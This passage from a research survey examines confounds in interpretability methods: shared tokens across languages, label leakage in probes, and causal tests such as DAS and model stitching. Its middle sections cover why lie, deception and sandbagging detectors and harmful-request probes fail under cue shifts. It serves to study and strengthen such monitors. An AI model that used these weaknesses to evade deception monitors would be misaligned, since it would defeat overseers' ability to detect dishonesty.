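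Placeholders remove associations between words but leave the sentence frame in place, and the probes depended on the frame. With five phrasings, a probe was at least 95% accurate on the phrasing it was trained on but averaged 67% on the others. When the researchers left two closely matched types of question out of training, accuracy on one of them was 8%. They also acknowledge that the labels in the main experiment partly coincided with the question's format. The probes therefore detect more than familiar associations, but it is unclear how much of what they detect is a general representation of causal direction.

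### Shared tokens between languages

Multilingual models usually have one vocabulary for all their languages, so a token that appears in both English and German text, such as "Paris", enters the model as the same vector in each. The same is true of numerals, punctuation, cognates such as "actor" in English and Spanish, and word fragments that happen to coincide. Some similarity between the languages is therefore present before the model computes anything.

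Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), in *False Friends Are Not Foes*, tested the effect of this overlap by training 24 small bilingual models, four for each of six language pairs. They ranked each pair's shared tokens by how similar their meanings are in the two languages. One model kept all the shared tokens, one kept only the more similar half, and one kept only the less similar half. For the fourth, they renumbered the second language's tokens so that the two vocabularies had nothing in common.

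Even without shared tokens, tokens with similar meanings had more similar activations across the two languages in a middle layer than tokens with different meanings. The gap was 0.5 to 1.0 standard deviations, compared with 1.3 to 5.1 when the models shared all the tokens or the more similar half. However, the training text consisted of sentences and their translations, in shuffled order, so the languages matched closely in content.

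Sharing only the less similar half of the tokens created false alignment. In the models for Turkish, Chinese, Arabic and Swahili, tokens with different meanings became more alike across languages than tokens with similar meanings. In the Spanish and German models, the two groups were about equally alike. High similarity between a token's activations in two languages may therefore show only that the model has one vector for that token.

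Kallini and colleagues then trained the models to judge, in English, whether one sentence follows from another, and tested them on the same task in the second language. Random guessing would be correct 33% of the time.

| Second language | No shared tokens | Less similar half shared | More similar half shared | All shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 43% | 75% | 74% | 75% |
| German | 35% | 69% | 70% | 69% |
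| Turkish | 38% | 52% | 56% | 49% |
| Chinese | 36% | 56% | 60% | 63% |
| Arabic | 33% | 49% | 61% | 61% |
| Swahili | 34% | 43% | 49% | 48% |

Without shared tokens, the skill barely transferred, even though the activations were partly aligned. Sharing even the less similar half of the tokens helped a great deal, perhaps because many of them still have related meanings. The tokens were split by similarity rank, so that half is not made up entirely of false friends.

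In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained models on two copies of English that were identical except that they used separate tokens. They added invented facts, such as one about a company that sells silver-plated bicycles, and varied how often each fact appeared in each copy. Their score compares the benefit of training on a fact in the other copy with that of training on it in the same copy, so 100% means that the two are equally useful.

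With separate tokens, the score was −2.6%, which is within the margin of error of zero. Yet the two sets of token vectors had a CKA of 0.68 after correction for chance, about as high as between separately trained models. A linear map fitted on 80% of the tokens raised the average cosine between the remaining tokens and their counterparts from 0.01 to 0.56. The model had learned much the same geometry in two places without connecting them. A linear map can therefore relate the representations of two languages inside one model even when no knowledge transfers between them.

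Sharing some tokens restored much of the transfer, but only if those tokens had the same meaning in both copies. When the copies shared the 2% most frequent tokens, which make up half of all text, the score rose to 60%. Two different selections of 8% of the vocabulary gave 67% and 52%, and the selection that covered more of the text scored higher. When both copies used the same tokens for different words, the score was again −2.6%.

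Gaber and colleagues also replaced Arabic words with English translations, keeping the Arabic word order and grammar. This raised the score between English and Arabic from 0.9% to 12.6%, compared with 3.0% when the dictionary was shuffled and −0.3% when the Arabic was spelled in Latin letters. The size of this gain is uncertain because the scores depend on the assumption that each repetition of a fact helps equally. A curve with diminishing returns fits the data better and gives a rise from 0.15% to only 0.49%. The result for the two copies of English is more reliable, since under both methods the score is near zero with separate tokens and at least 88% when nearly all tokens are shared.

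### Real sharing and flawed measurement

Shared tokens can lead a model to develop one representation for two languages. That representation is real, even if the model would not have developed it with separate vocabularies. A probe trained on English may work in Spanish because it detects the concept. A universality claim based on such a model should cover only models with shared vocabularies.

Words shared between the test sentences and their translations are a flaw in the measurement. Suppose a researcher checks whether each English sentence's nearest neighbour is its German translation, and most of the sentences contain a name or a date. The model could pass by matching "Merkel" with "Merkel" and "1976" with "1976", even if it represents everything else in the two languages differently.

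Retraining the model without shared tokens shows whether those tokens produced the shared representation. Removing names, numbers and other shared tokens from the test sentences, without changing the model, shows whether they inflated the score. If the score falls only after retraining, the shared representation depended on the shared tokens, but they did not inflate the score.

How a tokenizer splits text also matters. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) trained 39 models with a billion parameters each on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, alone or paired with English. They built each vocabulary of about 64,000 tokens from text in 419, 20, five or two languages. With fewer languages, each gets more tokens of its own, and the tokenizer splits fewer words into pieces.

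Vocabularies covering fewer languages made the languages look alike earlier in the network. For English and German, the first layer at which at least 90% of sentences matched their translations was layer 13 with a 419-language vocabulary and layer 10 with a two-language one. In layers 9 to 15, alignment was high with both the 419-language and the five-language vocabulary. A comparison at layer 5 could therefore suggest that one model has a shared representation and another doesn't, when the main difference between them is the tokenizer.

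Better vocabularies also make better models, which could explain the gain in alignment. Von Rad and colleagues used a regression to compare checkpoints of equal quality, measured by how well they predicted text or recalled facts. About three quarters of the vocabulary's effect on alignment remained. They call this a robustness check, not proof, and they trained only one model per configuration.

The improved alignment did not help the models learn. Adding English to the training data improved predictions of French, made little difference to German, and worsened predictions of Arabic and Chinese. The choice of vocabulary changed these effects by less than half a percentage point on average. As with the two copies of English, similar representations did not guarantee transfer.

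### What different scripts still share

Comparing languages with different scripts, such as English and Arabic, removes most shared spelling but not all shared tokens. Kallini and colleagues found that the tokens with the most similar meanings in English and in Chinese or Arabic were often English words that writers had mixed into the other language. Digits and web addresses can also appear unchanged in both languages.

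Tokens in two languages can correspond without being identical. In *Beyond Literal Token Overlap*, Hämmerl, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2025) measured how well a statistical program can match tokens between translated sentences, a property they call alignability. They trained one set of models to label parts of speech in one language and tested them in another. For language pairs with different scripts, the rank correlation with performance had a magnitude of 0.46 for alignability and 0.08 for a measure of literal overlap. Literal overlap did better for some other tasks, and in two of three recent large models it better predicted how similar the languages' representations were. The amount of training data also correlated with transfer between languages, so alignability may partly reflect which languages have more text.

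Using separate models with separate vocabularies, such as Zhou and colleagues' monolingual ones, does not rule out all of these explanations. Each model can learn to recognize "1976" or a transliterated "Merkel" in its own language, and a rotation fitted on translated sentences can map one model's representations of them to the other's. The rotation might then match sentences to their translations by names, numbers and topic alone.

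Translation also makes texts more similar in style, because translations tend to keep the source's sentence structure. Gaber and colleagues used Arabic text machine-translated from English. They acknowledge that this may make the two languages look more alike, so they repeated their main tests with text originally written in Russian. When a team looks for a concept direction by writing harmful requests in English and translating them into ten languages, any shortcut in the English wording that has a translation will also reappear in all ten.

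## Label leakage

Label leakage occurs when information about the label reaches a probe, or a map between two models, by a route other than the concept. A probe can then learn the label without detecting the concept. Wording can leak the label, and so can the way researchers prompted the model, collected and split the examples, or chose their settings. If several teams follow the same procedure, the same leak can make their probes agree across datasets and models.

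### Instructions left in the prompt

An easy way to collect lies is to tell a model to lie, usually in the system prompt, the text that sets a chatbot's role before the conversation starts. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) labeled its instructed-deception data according to this instruction, so a response counted as deceptive even if the model had disobeyed and told the truth. A probe can score perfectly on such data by detecting the instruction. Ignoring the activations at the instruction's tokens does not prevent this, because attention carries information from the instruction to every later position.

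Sometimes the instruction is the only difference between the classes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues that has this problem. Both classes in its training data contain the same true statements, which follow an instruction to be honest in one class and an instruction to be dishonest in the other.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) measured how much the choice of instructions affects probes of this kind. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, the pair of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of true statements. The figures for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct were similar. We would expect a general deception probe to depend less on the instructions, although different instructions may also evoke different kinds of deception.

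### Classes from different sources

Detectors of harmful requests often learn from two separate collections, one harmful and one harmless. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes of this kind on seven language models. The probes were at least 98% accurate on new examples from the same collections, but they caught only 0–43% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench. A baseline that used only the wording of the requests predicted 84–100% of the labels correctly in the original collections.

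To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request but keep its structure. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes on three of the models still flagged 63–92% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o also reworded the harmless versions of AdvBench and HarmBench, the probes flagged at most 17%. The probes relied on phrasing even though the models could distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. When the researchers asked the models directly whether requests were harmful, they were right at least 96.5% of the time.

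The low scores on AdvBench and HarmBench are harder to interpret because both collections contain only harmful requests. Accuracy therefore depends on the threshold, and a probe could miss nearly all of the requests while still ranking them above harmless ones in the same style. Rewording the harmful requests with GPT-4o would help show whether the probes classify a request as harmless just because GPT-4o has reworded it.

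Better-matched training data seem to reduce the problem. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* trained probes on JailbreakBench, whose harmless requests cover the same topics as its harmful ones. It tested them on XSTest, which includes harmless requests with alarming words, such as a question about killing a Python process. After transfer to another model, difference-of-means probes had an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.59 for a classifier based on word counts. Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40–80% of XSTest's harmless requests. AUROC and false-positive rate are different measures, but the contrast suggests that the problem comes more from the training data than from linear probes.

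### Length, position and answer tokens

Classes can also differ in length or position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an activation vector from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer when patched into another run. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could beat chance by detecting position alone. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* discarded early versions of its datasets because length or template predicted the label, and it matched the two classes for length in several of its final tasks.

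Answer tokens cause a similar problem. One probe that von Klinski and colleagues tested comes from a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?" Its direction is the activation vector for the answer "no" minus the vector for "yes". This difference includes whatever distinguishes "no" from "yes" in any context, along with anything related to honesty.

### Near-copies in the training and test sets

Suppose a dataset states each of 1,000 facts in ten ways, and a researcher puts a random 80% of the statements in the training set. For any test statement, the probability that none of its nine other versions is in the training set is about 0.2⁹, or one in two million, so a probe can succeed by recognising individual facts. A linear probe on 4,096-dimensional vectors has ample capacity to memorise them, since it can fit any labelling of up to 4,097 vectors in general position.

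A grouped split puts all versions of a fact in either the training set or the test set. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* grouped its TruthfulQA answers by question, used different claims for training and testing in its sycophancy data, and removed duplicates from another dataset. Grouping exposes reliance on memorised facts, but not on a cue that every group shares, such as an instruction to lie.

### Choices made on the test data

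Choosing a probe's layer by its test score inflates that score. Suppose a researcher trains a probe at each of a model's 80 layers and reports the best score on 50 true and 50 false test statements. If every probe were no better than chance and their scores were independent, the best AUROC would average about 0.64 instead of 0.5. Neighbouring layers give similar scores, so the real inflation is smaller. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* avoids this inflation by fixing the depth in advance at 60% of the way through every model.

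Researchers also choose the sign of a direction. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues computed one probe from the answers to "Are you being deceptive?" and reversed its direction because that had worked better in their experiments. On von Klinski and colleagues' data, the reversed probe had an AUROC of 0.20, so the original direction would have scored 0.80.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* shows how much using labels from the target dataset can improve a probe's score. A probe trained on role-play scenarios had an AUROC of 0.71 on reports about insider trading and 0.61 on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. The researchers then searched for the principal components that most improved the score on labelled target examples, and retrained the probe on the role-play data using only those components. On other examples from the target datasets, the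 AUROC rose to 0.93 for insider trading and 0.83 for sandbagging.

The paper presents these scores as an upper bound because the search used target labels. Testing on held-out examples guards against chance fits but not against a cue that runs through the whole target dataset. In a fairer test, a language model chose the components without any target data, using descriptions of the role-play examples that the components separated. The AUROC was 0.88 for insider trading and 0.66 for sandbagging. However, the researchers still used the layer that had transferred best in Ying and colleagues' analysis, which covered the same kinds of deception.

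### Maps fitted on the labelled task

A map between two models can also leak labels. Suppose a probe with weights w detects a concept in model B, and a researcher applies it to model A's activations x after a linear map M. This is the same as using the weights Mᵀw directly in model A. If the researcher trains M so that the probe's score predicts the labels, Mᵀw can become any direction in model A, including the best probe for A. For example, M = wuᵀ/‖w‖² gives the score u·x for any u. Success then shows only that some direction in A predicts the labels, and a random w would have worked just as well.

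Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, demonstrated the problem with stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a trained map. They trained one network to classify plain patches of colour and another to classify handwritten digits. After they trained a map on the colour labels, the combined network classified the patches with 100% accuracy, although the patches contained no digits. Stitching also worked when they replaced the first network with random vectors clustered around ten centres. They conclude that the maps succeed largely because the inputs form well-separated clusters, whatever the clusters represent.

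Fitting the map without labels is safer. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested whether each layer of a network was measured as most similar to itself. This held for every layer when the maps were fitted to match activations directly, but for only 64% of layers in one type of image classifier and 24% in another when the maps were trained on task labels. However, direct matching can be too strict, because it also penalises differences that later layers ignore (*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, 2025).

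Even without labels, the choice of prompts can carry information about the task. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, moved refusal directions between language models with linear maps and measured how often the target model then refused harmless requests. Directions moved with maps fitted on ordinary questions had 54% of the effect of the target's own direction. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the fitting data, without labels, raised this to 102%.

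The method itself produces part of the increase. The refusal direction is the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. A map that fits both groups well sends each average close to the target model's average for that group, so the mapped direction is close to the target model's own direction, whatever distinguishes the groups. The 54% is therefore better evidence that the models share structure beyond these prompts. Harmful and harmless prompts from other datasets gave 88%, so the gain does not depend entirely on one collection's phrasing. Random directions had almost no effect, but Armstrong and colleagues sent them through the map fitted on ordinary questions, so this control does not test the map fitted with the added prompts.

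A map fitted only on neutral text avoids label leakage. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* used 600 neutral sentences, and *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) used 12,800 neutral texts.

### What random labels can show

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the memorisation test that gives each distinct word a random class. They called it a control task and used it on probes that predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

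| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random parts of speech | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The nonlinear probe's accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo because that probe can memorise almost any labelling of the words. But it can only do so if the activations identify the words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes a similar objection, after a probing method scored 74% on random word labels even though it had seemed to learn little by itself in other tests.

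Label permutation is a simpler control. The researcher shuffles the labels across all examples and repeats the analysis, as *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) did ten times. If the researcher also chooses the layer again each time, the shuffled scores show how much that choice inflates the original score. Permutation can miss near-copies, because shuffling gives versions of the same fact different labels. Assigning one random label to all versions of a fact would expose them.

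Neither control reveals a cue that correlates with the true labels. If every lie follows an instruction to lie, a probe that detects the instruction has an AUROC of 1 on the real labels. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to the instruction, so the AUROC falls to 0.5, as it would for a probe that detects lies. Either probe could also have high selectivity.

Comparing a probe with random directions also fails to rule out label leakage. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that trained probes could distinguish prompts in an honesty test from real users' conversations, while random directions could not. This shows that an arbitrary direction doesn't separate the two, but a direction that detected the test's writing style would.

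A more targeted control shuffles labels only among examples with the same value of a suspected cue. The study of written reasoning shuffled labels among activation vectors from the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in another, so they used more than position. Researchers must suspect the right cue for this method to work, and it fails when the cue completely determines the label. For example, if every response to a dishonest instruction has the label "lie", shuffling labels within that group changes nothing.

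### Setting the cue against the label

A crossed design includes every combination of cue and label, so true and false statements each appear after both honest and dishonest instructions. Suppose a probe adds 1 point for a true statement and 3 points for an honest instruction.

| Statement | Score after an honest instruction | Score after a dishonest instruction |
|---|---|---|
| True | 4 | 1 |
| False | 3 | 0 |

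If the test data contain only true statements after honest instructions and false ones after dishonest instructions, the AUROC is 1. With all four combinations of statement and instruction, it is 0.75. With only the reverse pairings, it is 0, even though the probe ranks true statements above false ones when the instruction is the same. An AUROC near 0 on reversed data therefore shows that the cue outweighs the concept, but does not show that the probe fails to detect the concept. Ying and colleagues' expectation-inverted lies are also reversed data. Crossed designs can expose a cue that predicts the label perfectly in the training data, but only if researchers think to vary that cue.

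### Stress tests of lie detectors

Von Klinski and colleagues applied this approach to eight earlier probes for truth, lies or deception. They had three language models adopt 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Harry Potter wizard. Each model answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, truthfully as an ordinary assistant and falsely as a persona, which produced 8,916 responses in total.

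In this form, the system prompt gives away the label. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the persona's prompt. They then built three datasets that set truth against another variable:

- **Likelihood:** a game rewards wrong answers, which makes them more likely than correct ones.
- **Persona belief:** a character privately believes, for example, that 7 × 6 = 13, but the prompt allows either answer.
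- **Compliance:** the correct answer is in the wrong kind of brackets, and the wrong answer is in the kind that the prompt requires.

The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. The first two rows show versions of the same earlier probe, and the last row shows the researchers' own.

| Training data | Original prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
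| Simple facts | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| Simple facts in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| True facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| True facts after honest or untruthful instructions | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
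| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Simple facts plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Several probes that did well with the original prompts did much worse when both answers followed the persona's prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33. It scored 0.99 when both answers followed the ordinary assistant's prompt, so moving an answer to a different prompt does not alone explain the drop. On the compliance test, every earlier probe except "Are you being deceptive?" tended to rank wrong answers in the required brackets above correct answers in the wrong brackets.

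Von Klinski and colleagues attribute the failures at least partly to likelihood and compliance. But the compliance scores do not predict which probes fail on the personas. The probe trained on true and false answers to the same prompt had the lowest compliance score, yet reached 0.90 with the persona's prompt. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three tests but only 0.17 with the persona's prompt. The researchers conclude that other confounding variables probably remain.

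Some of the failures also depend on how the researchers define a lie. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if it fits the persona. A probe that tracked the persona's beliefs would fail by this standard, although it might detect a real representation.

The researchers' own probe adds training examples in which the system prompt calls for a wrong answer, so the correct answer violates the instructions. Its perfect scores on the likelihood and compliance tests are unsurprising, because its training data already includes cases where truth conflicts with both variables. The persona scores, which stayed at or above 0.90 in all three models, are better evidence. Even there, the labels may leak through tone, because the ordinary assistant wrote the true answers and the persona wrote the false ones. A wording-only baseline would measure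 how much tone reveals about the labels.

The same training data can also produce probes that rely on different cues in different models. The probe trained on true and false answers to the same prompt scored 0.03 on the compliance test in Llama 3.3 70B, 0.36 in Gemma 4 31B and 0.99 in Gemma 3 27B. Testing it only in Gemma 3 would have missed the compliance problem.

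## Causal tests

A probe can pass every check for shared wording and leaked labels and still detect a concept that the model doesn't use. Konrad and colleagues, cited in *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026), decoded the moral framing of a text from a language model's activations. The framing direction was nearly perpendicular to the direction behind the model's moral judgments and had no measurable effect on them. Finding a matching direction in other models would not change this. To find out whether a model uses a concept, a researcher has to change the representation and check whether the output changes as predicted.

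### Four interventions

In the table, h is a model's activation vector for an input, μ is the average activation vector, and d is a concept direction of length 1. The question is whether model B shares a concept that a researcher found in model A.

| Test | New activations | Prediction if A and B share the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | h − (d·(h − μ))d | Erasing A's mapped direction from B harms the same behaviour as erasing B's own |
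| Steering | h + αd | Adding A's mapped direction to B shifts B's answers as it shifts A's, and more so as α grows |
| Exchange between inputs | h + (d·(h′ − h))d, where h′ comes from another input | Each model answers as if only the concept had changed |
| Exchange between models | As above, but with the new value along d mapped from A | B answers as if its input had the value of the concept that A's input had |

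**Erasure** gives every input the same value along the direction d. If d represents harmfulness and the model's refusals depend on it, erasing d should bring the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests closer together. Erasing a random direction is a weak control because, in 4,096 dimensions, such a direction carries on average 1/4,096 of the variance, so erasing it barely changes the activations. A fairer control moves each activation vector in a random direction by the same distance that erasing d moves it. If erasing d has no effect, the concept may still matter, because other directions can carry the same information and backup components can take over.

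**Steering** shows that a model responds to a direction, but not that the model normally uses it. A large enough α will disrupt almost any model, so the effect has to exceed that of a random vector of equal length. The researcher should also check unrelated behaviours, because a vector that increases refusals may only make the word "no" more likely, which would also change the answers to arithmetic questions. The effect of B's own direction is a ceiling for the effect of the direction mapped from A. If the two models have equally wide activations, the researcher can also add A's direction to B without mapping it. This should fail if the models' axes differ. If the unmapped direction works as well as the mapped one, the mapped direction's success is not evidence for the map.

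**Exchange between inputs** is activation patching restricted to one direction. If d represents grammatical number, replacing the value along d for "The keys" with the value for "The key" should change the predicted verb from "are" to "is" but preserve other information about the subject, such as that it opens doors. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of input pairs for which the output changes as predicted. Patching the entire activation vector shows how much effect patching at this layer and token position can have.

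**Exchange between models** combines patching with a map. Zhou and colleagues did this with monolingual models, using unrotated activations and random vectors as controls and the target model's own activations as the ceiling. They moved whole activation vectors, so their results do not isolate a single concept. Moving only the mapped value along one direction would test a narrower claim, and the researcher could then check whether other properties of the input stayed the same.

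### Dormant pathways

Researchers often use distributed alignment search (DAS) to find the direction to exchange. DAS trains d until the exchange produces the desired output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that DAS can find a direction the model does not use. They illustrate the problem with a network of three hidden units. For an input x, the units take the values (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals x. The table shows what happens when a researcher runs the network on the input 1 and patches in activations from the input 5.

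| What the researcher patches | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| All three units | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| The direction (0.44, 0.55, 0.71) | (3.0, 2.5, 4.3) | 9.3 |

The network passes its input to the output through the third unit, so (0, 0, 1) is the natural direction to patch. But patching along (1, 1, 0) produces the same output. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second, which Makelov and colleagues call dormant, can affect the output but is zero for every input. Patching along (1, 1, 0) uses the difference in the first unit to activate the second.

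They found a real case in a task where GPT-2 has to work out who receives an object. For example, after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next name should be "Mary". DAS found a direction that seemed to encode the order of the names, but it was in a layer that, according to earlier work, contributes almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction in the residual stream, which they argue is less prone to this problem, and further experiments supported that direction.

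Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the patch rarely succeeded. In the disputed layers, interchange intervention accuracy was at most 4.2%, although GPT-2 solves 91.6% of the examples. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how far the patch shifted the model's preference between the two names.

Wu and colleagues also criticise the test for dormant pathways. It removes the part of a direction that has no effect through the next weights, then patches along what remains. If the effect shrinks a lot, the test labels the direction an illusion. In the small network, this reduces the output for (0, 0, 1) from 5 to 1.8, so the test rejects the correct direction. They say the original code also rescales the remainder to length 1. This brings the output back to 5, so the correct direction passes, although they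 expected rescaling to make the problem worse. But (1, 1, 0) passes too, because its rescaled remainder is the same. Without rescaling, (1, 1, 0) fails with an output of 2.6, so neither version of the test can distinguish the two directions in this network. Ordinary runs of the network can distinguish them, because the third unit varies with the input and the second never does.

### When one direction has more effect than the whole vector

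Another problem appears in the last row of the table, where patching one direction raises the output by 8.3 but patching all three units raises it by only 4. Patching the rest of the vector would lower it by 4.3. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts always add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. Training that rewards a larger effect will favour such a direction, even if that direction doesn't isolate the concept any better.

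They tested this in 14 language models. At the last layer, DAS directions trained with the usual loss had more effect than the whole activation vector in 1,103 of 1,168 cases. The median effect was 1.6 to 3.0 times that of the whole vector, depending on the model. When they trained DAS to match the effect of the whole vector, the median difference fell to 3%, so the excess comes mainly from the training objective. The excess persisted when the paired sentences differed only in grammatical number, so it did not depend on a second feature working against the first.

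In six smaller models, patching the DAS direction had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole vector at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, it changed the output even though patching the whole vector had no significant positive effect. In one example, patching the whole vector at a single verb in a movie review had about 10% of the effect of switching the entire review, while patching only the DAS direction there had 86%. Most of the DAS effect disappeared when the researchers held attention fixed, so the direction worked mainly by changing how much later layers attended to the verb.

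DAS could thus find a strong "sentiment direction" in two models at layers where neither uses sentiment, so a comparison between models should include whole-vector patching in each. Difference-of-means directions are safer in this respect. Excluding the name task, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that these directions had 0.88 times the total effect of the whole vector.

### Model stitching

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's entire layer. The researcher connects the early layers of network A to the later layers of network B through a small layer that converts A's activations, and trains only that small layer. If the combined network is about as accurate as B, researchers usually conclude that the two representations are compatible. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) argued that stitching can reveal aspects of representations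 that CKA cannot.

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found a reason to be cautious about interpreting successful stitching. They stitched 16 small image classifiers in all 256 ordered pairs, joining every layer of network A to every layer of network B instead of only corresponding ones. A layer from A worked well in place of almost any layer at the same or an earlier relative depth in B, even a distant one. Stitching mostly failed with untrained networks, so the stitching layer could not solve the task alone. To explain why distant layers worked, Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the networks may preserve most of the image's detail through all their layers. Their other explanation, the hacking hypothesis, is that the stitching layer may produce activations that B would never normally receive but that still lead to the right answer.

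Smith and colleagues' experiments where colour patches and random clusters passed as digits support the hacking hypothesis. In another experiment, the researchers stitched a digit classifier to itself but shifted the labels by one, so that an image of a 7 had to be classified as an 8. This also worked, especially in the later layers. The classifier must represent 7 and 8 differently, since it can tell them apart, yet judged by stitching accuracy, the two representations would be equivalent. The researchers also joined an ImageNet classifier, without its last layer, to the last layer of a birdsong classifier. The combined network sorted ten kinds of photograph with 88% accuracy, compared with 78% for the birdsong network on its own task.

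These results follow from simple geometry. An affine map can send ten points that span nine dimensions to any ten targets. Once A's activations form ten tight clusters, the stitching layer can therefore send each cluster to a region that B assigns to the required class. High accuracy then shows only that A separates the classes. Tests of a single concept are even more vulnerable to this problem, because labels such as "harmful" and "harmless" require only two clusters.

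### Matching activations instead of labels

Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector for each layer to recognise activations outside the layer's normal range. When they trained the stitching layer on task labels, the detector could often separate the stitched activations completely from B's normal ones, even though accuracy stayed high. This happened even when they stitched some layers to themselves, where the stitching layer started as the identity map and no correction was needed.

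Direct matching fits the stitching layer to B's activations for the same inputs. With this method, high similarity scores came with activations in the normal range. Direct matching was also better than training on labels at finding the corresponding layer in a network with a different random seed. In one type of image classifier, it was right 66% of the time when matches were scored by accuracy and 93% when they were scored by distance, compared with 35% for training on labels. Every method did poorly in vision transformers, where the best, CKA, was right only 35% of the time.

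A close match at the join between two stitched models does not guarantee a close match at the output. In *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues stitched large vision models and found that small errors in early layers grew as they passed through the rest of the network. Training the stitching layer to match the receiving model's final features, rather than its features at the join, reduced this problem. To control for the extra trainable layer, they also inserted the same layer into each model alone. The stitched models were more accurate than these controls, so the added layer does not explain all of their performance.

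The same study also found that a stitch can fail because of how the stitching layer is trained. When Mai and colleagues joined two models at layer 2, training on labels alone gave 25% accuracy, while training first on final features and then on labels gave 52%. The lower accuracy was therefore not evidence of incompatible representations. This casts doubt on Balogh and Jelasity's argument that training on labels can still provide evidence that two representations are not functionally similar.

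*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* proposes a stricter test, which checks whether the two networks ignore the same differences between inputs. For each training image, the researchers start from random noise and adjust the pixels until A's activations at the join nearly match those for the original. They train the stitching layer to reproduce B's responses to these synthetic images, then measure how well the stitched network agrees with B on ordinary images. If B relies on cues that A ignores, its responses to the synthetic images will be a poor guide to its responses to ordinary ones, and agreement will be low.

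In one test, A was trained on photographs in which a coloured pixel revealed the class, while B was trained on ordinary photographs. The two networks appeared highly similar in the deep layers under standard stitching, but agreement fell to chance under the stricter test. Agreement also fell, though less sharply, between networks that differed only in their random seed, so a low score does not prove that two networks rely on different concepts. The study covers only image classifiers. The method would be harder to apply to text, because a word cannot change gradually as a pixel can.

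### Model Alignment Search

Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, combines stitching with DAS to test whether networks share the part of a representation that affects behaviour. The method learns a rotation Qᵢ, with a scale factor, for each network i. The rotation places the information relevant to the behaviour in the first k coordinates and everything else in the remaining ones. If D keeps the first k coordinates and sets the others to zero, an exchange from network j to network i produces

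h′ᵢ = Qᵢ⁻¹[(I − D)Qᵢhᵢ + DQⱼhⱼ].

For networks of equal width, the method replaces k coordinates of the target's activations and leaves the rest unchanged. It trains the rotations on exchanges within each network and in both directions between the networks. Its score is the interchange intervention accuracy on new examples in the worst-performing direction. These requirements make it stricter than stitching, which replaces the whole vector, goes in only one direction between the networks, and can use information in A that A itself does not use.

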